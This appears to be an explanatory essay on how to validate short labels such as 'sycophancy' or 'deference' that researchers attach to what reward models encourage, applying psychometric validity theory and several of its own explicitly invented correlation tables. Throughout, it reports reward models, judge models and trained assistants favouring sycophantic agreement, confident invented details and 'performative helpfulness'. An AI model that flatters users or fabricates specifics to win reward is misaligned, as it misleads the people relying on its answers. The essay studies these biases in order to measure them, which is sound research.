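# Construct validity of natural-language labels for what a reward trains models toward

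## What does a label for a reward claim?

A large language model first learns to predict text, and then to behave as an assistant. In the second stage, its developers score each response with a number, the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody writes down most of what the reward encourages. Researchers work it out afterwards and usually report it in a word or two, such as "sycophancy", "verbosity" or "confident answers". Such a word or short description is a label. It describes an incentive, which is a feature of responses that raises the reward when the other features stay fixed.

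These labels are in everyday use. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Language models now write labels too. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used one to propose descriptions of what a reward model overvalues, then tested them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained a model to write whole grading guides that reproduce a reward model's choices. In each case, a short text summarizes a very complicated object. Judging whether the evidence for a label is good enough requires first knowing what the person using it has asserted.

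### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is usually preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains it, while the other is a vague remark about light and "basically just physics". An annotator, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, picks the first. Some interfaces allow ties or ask how much better the winner is, but developers mostly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected".

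Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the label "chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Annotators also work under time pressure and with instructions of varying clarity, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they may reward confidence even in wrong answers.

Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. This is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number, r, for a response. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

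P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A wins about 73 in 100 comparisons. If A scored 4.0 instead, the difference would be 3 and the prediction about 95 in 100. The procedure records which response the annotator picked but not why. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. With the original scores, that loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if she picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

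The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.73. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. This means a label has to describe a comparison between more and less of some feature on the same prompt. The pairs also limit what can be learned. The same book warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

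The last step uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers can also use best-of-N sampling, a cruder method that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Some replace the reward model with a judge model, a language model that rates responses against written criteria.

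A reward combines everything the annotators cared about into a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the factors in that number, along with the annotators' culture and the interface they happened to use. A label for the reward names one of these factors.

### Annotators, reward model, trained model

"The reward prefers confident answers" could describe what annotators preferred, what the reward model scores highly, or what the trained model learned. People often conflate these claims, even though one can be true when another is false.

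In a hypothetical case, a company collects comparisons of answers to home-repair questions and trains a reward model on them, and an automated tool labels the reward "prefers confident answers". To check the label, the team shows annotators the same answer with and without "I think" and "probably", and the annotators split evenly. They had been choosing correct answers, and in the original pairs most of the correct answers came from a stronger model that also hedged less. Given the same edited pairs, the reward model scores the unhedged version 0.8 higher on average, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 69%. The team then examines the assistant it trained with this reward. The assistant hedged in 2% of its answers before training and still does, because there was almost no hedging to remove. Training raised the score mostly by adding numbered steps. The label is therefore true of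 the reward model, but false of the annotators and of what the assistant learned.

Human and reward-model preferences also differ in real measurements. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people and models pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness). Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's. Sycophancy did not follow this pattern. The reward models were about as likely as people to prefer the sycophantic version, while language models acting as judges picked it roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Describing the annotators as favoring sycophancy would therefore be wrong, even though that label fits the judge models.

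Sodhi and colleagues found that grading guides optimised against a reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons, while guides optimised against the raw user votes reached about 64%. They attribute the difference to the reward model smoothing over noisy votes. This smoothing helps a tool that writes labels, but it also means that a description that fits the reward model well may not fit the people behind it.

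A label that fits a reward may not fit the model trained on it. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* starts from the worry that nobody knows whether language models accurately learn the preferences in their feedback data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined human votes, a reward model and trained assistants separately, gives that worry some support. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions tested. Yet two of the paper's measures of sycophancy fell when best-of-N sampling used that model to select responses. One of those two, repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, rose during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't explain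 all of the sycophancy in the finished assistant.

### Four claims in one sentence

Now take the sentence "this reward encourages sycophancy", and suppose that its author has at least settled on the reward model as the subject. The sentence still bundles four claims:

- Presence: some responses are sycophantic, and other responses to the same prompts are less so.
- Cause: the sycophancy itself raises the reward, as opposed to something that tends to come with it.
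- Meaning: the feature deserves the name "sycophancy", and not "agreement", "politeness" or "warmth".
- Range: the effect holds across a stated set of prompts.

Wang and colleagues' formal definition of a bias is a good place to see how these fit together. They define an attribute A as a description in ordinary language plus a classifier that decides, yes or no, whether a text has it. The strength of a reward model's bias towards A is then

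R(A) = average over prompts x from U of [R(x, response with A) − R(x, response without A)]

where each pair of responses should differ only in A. The classifier handles presence. The subtraction handles cause, so long as the pairs really are matched. U, the chosen distribution of prompts, fixes the range. Meaning has no term in the formula at all. It sits in the link between the description and the classifier, and the arithmetic can come out perfectly for a feature with the wrong name.

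Presence is often a nontrivial claim. The evidence for it is that raters, human or automated, can read the responses and agree on which ones have the feature. In preference data, the two responses in a pair must also differ on the feature before a vote can provide any evidence about it. For this reason, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. A dataset can provide very little evidence about a feature. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far responses validate the user, and in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, the preferred response and its rival were equally agreeable in 69.8% of pairs.

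The usual evidence for a causal claim is that responses with the feature win more often. In a training set that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. The annotators may have liked lists, but it could equally be that better-organised answers tend to contain them. Edited pairs, in which someone adds or removes the feature and leaves the rest alone, provide more direct evidence of cause. Movva and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their features may not causally affect human choices, but observe that a model can learn a feature regardless. A feature that merely accompanied the annotators' real reasons can therefore become a cause of reward in the model trained on their votes, so anyone making a causal claim needs to specify whether it concerns the annotators' choices or the model's rewards.

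A label's ordinary meaning can claim more than the data support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement, validating something that calls for correction or resistance. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker comparisons, they found that the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. This gap is evidence of a preference for agreement, but not all of that agreement is sycophancy. On factual claims where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore correct, the gap was 14.5 points. How much of the overall gap reflects sycophancy depends on how often the user was wrong.

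An automated label can be wrong in the same way. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points. Reading the examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what the prompts asked. That seems more plausible than the obvious label, "annotators dislike environmentalism", because 75% of those annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. Wang and colleagues ran a search on questions about made-up events and reported that a reward model favours brief quotations attributed to officials. When they tested a broader description, specific invented details of any kind, the reward rose for that too. The quotation label was accurate, but it covered only one case of a broader and more worrying preference. Evidence about what a label means has to come from comparing measures, such as checking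 that different tests of sycophancy agree with each other and can be distinguished from tests of warmth or plain agreement. Psychologists call this problem construct validity.

The last part of the claim is its range, which is supported by finding the same preference across different kinds of prompts and annotators. The reward model that Wang and colleagues studied strongly favoured lists on how-to questions but showed no such preference on a broad mixture of prompts, so "prefers lists" is right for the first set and wrong for the second. A preference can also reverse direction. On moral and interpersonal claims where the user was in the wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of +23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Readers may assume that a label with no stated range applies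 everywhere, which this evidence suggests will usually be too broad.

### What hangs on the name

The name given to a reward matters because developers act on it, even though the reward works the same whatever people call it.

Researchers use the label to decide which data to change. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly disfavour refusals, and that in the clearest examples the voters chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere. The description was accurate enough to pick out the right pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had more mixed results with training examples designed to penalise each of their five features. Disagreement with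 human judgement fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward model already favoured sycophantic responses slightly less than people did, so the correction moved it further from human judgement.

The label also affects how people test the model. Sodhi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on votes from a general population of users favours responses that accept the user's premise, sound confident and deliver something concrete, even with minor inaccuracies. They describe this both as "performative helpfulness" and as mild sycophancy. A tester given the label "sycophancy" will probably write prompts that try to elicit flattery, while one given "performative helpfulness" is more likely to check code and lists for invented details. The two tests could easily lead to different conclusions about the same model.

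A label can also make a reward sound better than it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy. The resulting criteria reward responses that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately 5.98 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria for the opposite value. The researchers chose supportiveness because they expected it to cause problems, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about typical criteria. But a developer who relied on the rubric's title would have had no reason to test for sycophancy.

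People outside a company may have little besides the label to judge what went wrong with a model and whether a fix has worked. When OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, its public explanation was "sycophancy". Lambert notes that because commercial training of this sort is closed, outsiders can't check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received. They can't inspect the reward either.

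## What does construct validity require of a label?

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association had to recommend what research a publisher should do before selling a psychological test. An employer who hires workers with a block-building test can check whether the scores predict good work, and a teacher can check whether a spelling test samples the words her pupils should know. A test of anxiety is harder to check because nobody has a true record of people's anxiety to compare it with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes what could serve as evidence instead. Cronbach and Meehl used the word "construct" for the attribute that a tester postulates to explain the scores. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that explanation.

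Cronbach and Meehl warn against treating human ratings as the standard for judging other measures of a construct. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Whether the patient counts the dots in a test drawing may be just as good or as poor a sign of rigidity, so the psychiatrist's rating is one more measure of the construct. The same reasoning applies when researchers label a reward "sycophantic". If a judge model and a human rater disagree about sycophancy, the judge model is not necessarily wrong.

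### The predictions behind a name

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation can be reported without interpretation, but calling X a test of "anxiety proneness" is an interpretation, and X might instead measure "academic aspiration", or how much students care about academic success. The two labels lead to different predictions about, for instance, how X should relate to sweating over a threat of losing money, so further results could help decide between them. In the example, X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make it fairly safe to reject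 "academic aspiration".

Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of such predictions a nomological network. The laws in this network link constructs to observations and to other constructs, and at least some of them must involve something observable. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a name without predictions has almost no content.

Part of the nomological network for "deference to the user's view" is easy to write down. Suppose a user asks whether a poem works better without its last stanza, and one reply favours the cut while the other opposes it. If a reward encourages deference, the reply that agrees with the user should score higher, and the ranking should reverse when the user takes the opposite view. If the user states no view, the advantage should disappear. Under a reward that favours polite prose, the ranking would not reverse with the user's view.

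When a prediction like this fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the measure does not capture the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test of it. Researchers may revise the theory, but they need fresh data to test the revision. This rule matters for labels because researchers whose prediction about "sycophancy" fails can very easily decide that the reward must favour "warmth" and present the same data as support for the new label.

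Economists use similar reasoning when they ask people what they would pay for cleaner rivers. There is no market price to check the answers against, so they test whether the answers change as theory predicts. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this approach to six language models. They told each model that it was advising a household and asked it to vote on water-quality policies at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, whatever the tax. When they asked it for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, so the votes and the stated maximums can't both be measuring what clean water is worth.

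The two newest models in the study passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, although their valuations averaged about four and six times the human estimates. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows a model's valuations are coherent, not that they are correct, since a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb. Similarly, a network of confirmed predictions supports the label "deference" only over rival labels that imply different predictions.

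Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to report a degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid. Their method gives rough bounds. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16% (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with performance on a problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that creativity explains is 36% (.60 squared). Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. This range is wide, but bounds like these would be more informative than most statements about what a sycophancy score measures.

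### A worked matrix: deference, praise and length

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this theory into a procedure. They start from the fact that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one early example, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because raters let a general impression of each teacher influence every rating. Variance that comes from the method is called method variance.

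To separate a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods. Different methods of measuring the same trait should give similar results, which is convergent evidence. Results for different traits should be less closely correlated, which is discriminant evidence.

The following example for a reward label uses invented numbers. Human raters and a judge model each score 500 pairs of responses to prompts in which the user states an opinion. They score how much more the first response defers to the user's view than the second, how much more it praises the user, and how much longer it is. The table gives the correlations between the six sets of scores. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning how closely a measure's scores agree when the measurement is repeated.

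| Invented data: a judge that passes | Human deference | Human praise | Human length | Judge deference | Judge praise | Judge length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human deference | (.65) | | | | | |
| Human praise | .34 | (.73) | | | | |
| Human length | .10 | .17 | (.82) | | | |
| Judge deference | **.60** | .27 | .08 | (.81) | | |
| Judge praise | .24 | **.68** | .15 | .38 | (.81) | |
| Judge length | .07 | .15 | **.86** | .11 | .19 | (.93) |

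The bold figures are the correlations between human and judge ratings of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske first require these to be well above zero, and .60, .68 and .86 are. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. For deference, .60 is well above the .24 between human ratings of deference and judge ratings of praise, and the .27 between human ratings of praise and judge ratings of deference.

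A harder requirement is that the .60 correlation should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which shared method variance inflates. This requirement is met, since the judge's deference and praise scores correlate only .38. Lastly, the correlations between traits should follow the same pattern throughout the table. In every part of it, deference and praise correlate most strongly, followed by praise and length, then deference and length.

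Now suppose that the team replaces the judge with another model. The human scores stay the same, so only the judge's rows change:

| Invented data: a judge that fails | Human deference | Human praise | Human length | Judge deference | Judge praise | Judge length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge deference | **.35** | .16 | .05 | (.89) | | |
| Judge praise | .17 | **.48** | .11 | .70 | (.88) | |
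| Judge length | .07 | .15 | **.86** | .13 | .19 | (.93) |

This judge's "deference" scores correlate .70 with its own "praise" scores and only .35 with human ratings of deference. The .35 is modest but real convergent evidence. However, given the .70, the judge barely separates the two traits, so a label based on its deference scores could just as well describe praise. The praise scores have a problem too, since their .48 is also below .70. Repeating the judge's ratings would not expose any of this. Its deference scores are more reliable than the first judge's (.89 against .81), so a team that chose between the judges on consistency would pick the worse one.

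### Trait, method and error

Campbell and Fiske left the statistical treatment of the matrix to others. The usual factor model writes each score as a sum of three parts:

score = λ · trait + μ · method + error

If the scores, the traits and the methods all have a variance of 1, and the three parts are unrelated, then λ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait and μ² is the share that comes from the method. The numbers in the second table come from a model of this kind. Human deference ratings have λ = .70. The second judge's deference scores have λ = .50 and μ = .80, and its praise scores have λ = .60 and μ = .72. The true correlation between deference and praise is .40. The two important correlations then follow:

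human deference with judge deference = .70 × .50 = .35

judge deference with judge praise = (.50 × .60 × .40) + (.80 × .72) = .12 + .58 = .70

Only .12 of the .70 reflects a real connection between deferring and praising. The remaining .58 comes from something in the judge that raises both scores, perhaps a general tendency to score friendly replies higher. Deference accounts for 25% of the variance in this judge's deference scores, method for 64% and error for 11%. For the first judge, the figures are 72%, 9% and 19%.

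The model also helps diagnose the fault. Human praise scores correlate only .16 with the second judge's deference scores, which is consistent with the judge scoring on a general impression that the human raters do not share. A correlation of .55 would instead suggest that the judge was detecting real praise and labeling it deference. A better definition in the judge's instructions might fix that mislabeling, but would probably do less about a general impression.

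This assumes that the human and judge methods are independent, which is doubtful when developers have trained the judge on human ratings. If the two method parts correlate .50, and μ = .40 for human deference ratings, the agreement on deference rises from .35 to .51 without the judge getting any better. But the correlation between human deference and judge praise also rises, from .17 to .31, so the gap between the two correlations hardly changes. Campbell and Fiske make the general point that when methods overlap, the absolute level of agreement is misleading, but researchers can still ask how far it exceeds the correlations between different traits.

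Three traits and two methods give 15 correlations, and the model has 15 unknowns (six λs, six μs and three correlations between traits). Because the two counts are equal, the data cannot show that the model is wrong. Adding a third method gives 36 correlations and 21 unknowns. That method could be a word count for length and, for deference, a record of whether the response changes sides when the user does.

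Real matrices tend to look more like the second table. Campbell and Fiske, who said they had not gone looking for bad examples, reprint one in which schoolchildren's ratings of each other for courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while peer ratings of courtesy correlated .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The best set they found came from an assessment of clinical psychology students, who were rated on 22 traits by themselves, their teammates and staff. Only 13 of those traits showed clearly significant validity in all three comparisons between sources.

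Discriminant evidence also covers only the traits in the matrix. The first judge's scores distinguish deference from praise and length, but nobody has shown that they distinguish it from warmth, which was not in the matrix.

### Pairs, prompts and whole models

The meaning of a correlation depends on the items it is computed across, and the invented tables use pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose instead that we pool four responses, two to each of two prompts. On a request for feedback about a poem, the responses score 5 and 6 for deference and receive rewards of 3.0 and 2.5. On a maths question, they score 1 and 2 for deference and receive −1.0 and −1.5. Across all four responses, deference and reward correlate at .93, yet on both prompts the more deferential response got the lower reward. The correlation is high only because the poem responses have both higher deference scores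 and higher rewards than the maths responses. Since the zero point of a reward is arbitrary for each prompt, the difference in reward between the prompts may be meaningless.

Differences within pairs are therefore the right unit for testing an incentive. Averages for each prompt can show, for example, which topics attract deferential replies, and averages for whole models show whether the assistants that defer more also praise more. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that an attribute can cause differences between people without the same relation holding within any one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to model what happens within them.

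Comparing whole language models can mislead because larger models do better on nearly everything, so their scores rise together whether or not the tests share an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined what abilities lie behind scores on many benchmarks. Ordinary factor models, borrowed from research on human abilities, tend to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error.

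Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the factor model with the scaling-law approach. It assumes that a language model's size influences its capabilities, and that these capabilities influence its benchmark scores, with error added at that last step. When fitted to benchmark results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, it did better than the factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

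A factor model used to support a label should explicitly include any known common cause. If longer responses contain more praise and more deference, a factor analysis that ignores length may return a "sycophancy" factor that mostly reflects length. Kearns's work makes it possible to test such a structure against alternatives and quantify it. But it concerns capabilities across models, not rewards across responses, and a good fit would not prove that a factor's name is correct.

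### Two ways for a name to be wrong

The jingle fallacy is treating different things as the same because they share a name. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. With reward labels, one team might use "deference" for abandoning a correct answer under pressure and another for agreeing about matters of taste. Such a mismatch shows up as poor convergence, meaning that supposed measures of the same trait fail to correlate.

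The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. "Social intelligence" is the classic case. Campbell and Fiske reanalyse a study in which three tests of it (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with each other at only .23 to .31. The sense-of-humour test correlated more strongly with a vocabulary test, at .40. The results gave no reason to think the tests measured anything distinct from general mental ability. Treating the second judge's "deference" and "praise" scores as measures of two different things comes close to the same mistake.

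Reward labels written by different tools are especially prone to jangles, because two tools can describe the same preference in different words. A report that lists five biases in a reward may therefore describe only three. Finding the overlap requires scoring the same responses for all five and checking how the scores correlate, since comparing names and definitions isn't enough.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

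Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They disagree with the theory described so far, which bases validity on how well the evidence fits together. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it correlates with other attributes.

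Borsboom develops the same argument in his thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, but is blunter about nomological networks. He says that psychology has no theories precise enough to deserve the term and suggests "nomological sketchwork" instead. He also separates meaning from reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but refer to the same planet, and what a test measures is a matter of reference. Correlations and expert judgements belong to validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid, but the test is valid or not regardless of what anyone has found out.

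This objection is a strong one for rewards, and it is easier to act on for them than in psychology. Nobody can raise a person's intelligence slightly, keep everything else the same and repeat the test. A researcher with access to a reward model can come close to that by scoring a response before and after an edit. She can also retrain the reward model to favour deference and check whether a labelling method detects the change. A label supported only by correlations is hard to defend when researchers can run such experiments.

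However, experiments that edit responses still need the older theory. Suppose she adds "You're right about the ending, and" to the front of a reply and the reward rises by 0.4. She now knows that the edit caused the increase, but it made the reply longer, warmer and more conversational as well as more deferential. To attribute the 0.4 to deference, she needs some way of measuring those features in text. Those measures need convergent and discriminant evidence like any others, so the matrix still helps to establish what in the edit raised the reward.

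Length easily meets the requirement that the attribute exist, because anyone can count it. Deference is less straightforward, because a reply can defer by adopting the user's conclusion, by leaving out contrary evidence or by apologising for an earlier answer that was right. If the reward rises for omitted evidence but not for apologies, "deference" may be a real attribute of text and still be too broad a name for what raises the reward. The label can be true however the reward model computes the reward, even if no single component of the model represents deference.

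Borsboom's standard is also too weak for a label in one respect, because he denies that validity comes in degrees. If deference changed the reward by only 0.001, it would meet both of his conditions, but "this reward encourages deference" would be a misleading summary. His definition suits an IQ test, which is meant to measure one attribute. A reward combines dozens of attributes, so a label also needs an estimate of how strongly its attribute affects the reward, much as Cronbach and Meehl wanted estimates of how strongly a construct affects test scores.

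### Whether the use matters

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service described validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support interpretations and actions based on test scores. This judgement draws on six kinds of consideration: the content of the test, the processes behind the answers, the structure of the scoring, how far results generalise, relations with other measures, and consequences. Borsboom replies that validity "is not a judgment at all", only the property that people judge.

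Including consequences is the controversial part, but Messick's position is narrower than it may sound. A bad outcome counts against a measure's validity only when it comes from one of two faults: the measure leaves out part of the construct, or it picks up something irrelevant. Suppose a developer penalises "sycophancy" and the assistant stops agreeing with users who are right. If this happened because the measure counted all agreement as sycophancy, it picked up something irrelevant, and the outcome is evidence against it. If the measure was accurate and users simply miss being flattered, the developer has a product decision to make, but the users' reaction is not evidence against the label.

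Messick also argues that the value judgements in a construct's name should be examined. "Deference" sounds like a fault, but many of the same responses could be described as "respect for the user's view". Choosing either name means taking a position on whether to train the behaviour away. He suggests looking at the evidence from several value perspectives to see which of the rival names it still supports.

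Six considerations offer little guidance about where to start. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed that testers first write out the argument from test responses to the intended use, including its assumptions, and then check the assumptions that most need support. Messick describes how Kane did this for a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and found seven assumptions to address. Messick thought the list left out the assumption that strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as it does when scores are added into a total.

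The validity argument for a reward label depends heavily on how the label will be used. A tester who hears "this reward encourages deference" and writes fifty prompts to look for it needs the label only to be plausible, since a wrong label would waste just an afternoon. A developer who plans to delete every training pair in which the deferential response won needs four things to be true, each of which can fail on its own: the ratings separate deference from correct agreement, deference itself raises the reward, the finding holds on the kinds of prompts in the training data, and the deletion does not remove something useful that tends to come with deference.

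Measurement specialists still disagree about whether "validity" should cover both the interpretation and the use of test scores. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the professional testing standards, which treats the two as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers them incompatible concerns that need different methods. Cizek's separation seems more practical for rewards, because several teams may use one label for different purposes. They can share evidence about what the label means, but each purpose needs its own evidence that the label is good enough.

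### What researchers actually do

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. About 61% of the benchmarks measured something with several parts, as "sycophancy" probably is, and for these they recommend measuring each part separately. They also recommend testing irrelevant demands, such as a required answer format, on their own, which is a way to estimate method variance.

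Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon, which is about the minimum for convergent evidence, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because chance-corrected agreement between reviewers was .52 on the 46 articles that two of them read. The review covers benchmarks, not reward labels, but the measures behind a label are often built in the same way, with a definition, a set of prompts and an automatic scorer.

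## If a label predicts the reward, is it the right label?

The main evidence offered for automatically written labels is that they predict preferences. A tool keeps a description if it helps predict which response annotators picked or which one a reward model scores higher. This is a sensible first test, because a label that predicts nothing is clearly wrong. How strongly passing supports a label depends on what made the predictions and whether a different label would also have passed.

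### From pairs of responses to a name

Movva and colleagues start with an embedding model, which converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a new list that represents how the two responses differ, but a person can't interpret it.

A sparse autoencoder makes that record easier to read. It is a small neural network that describes each record with 32 new numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original record from them. Only about four of the 32 may be non-zero for a typical pair, so the network rebuilds the records best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using lists while the other uses paragraphs. A feature is positive when the first response has more of what it captures and negative when the second does. This stage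 does not use the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of seven datasets.

The features come without names. To name one, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature is unusually strong and ask what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this five times with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which response fits the description better, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between those marks and the feature's actual values. The description with the highest fidelity becomes the label if its correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

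Average fidelity was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. That is much better than principal components, a standard statistical alternative, which averaged 0.13 with about five features passing. But with 300 pairs and 32 features to test, a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to be significant, and at that level the marks and the feature share only about 3% of their variance. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because three possible marks can't follow a continuous number closely and GPT-5-mini makes mistakes. Some is probably a real problem, because GPT-5 sees only pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values, so its description may fit those pairs well and ordinary ones badly. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs from across the range.

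The last step brings in the annotators' choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = sigmoid(α + β · feature + γ · difference in length)

Here β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning among pairs with the same difference in length, the only other property the equation holds fixed. The researchers convert β into the difference in win rate between pairs in which the first response has more of the feature and pairs in which the second does. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19-point increase. On HH-RLHF, a feature described as expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly was associated with a 14-point decrease. Admitting doubt and dodging a question differ, and annotators may not treat them alike, so shortening the second result to "prefers confident answers" could be misleading.

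### What the prediction score covers

Movva and colleagues then predicted the annotators' choices from all the features together and compared the predictions with those of a reward model trained for the same task. They scored both by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a method gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the annotator chose the first response than in a random pair where the annotator chose the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

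| Dataset | AUC from features | AUC from reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values and controversial topics) | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (comments compared by upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

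Capturing 67% of the black-box signal is a good result for a method that uses about four numbers per pair. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

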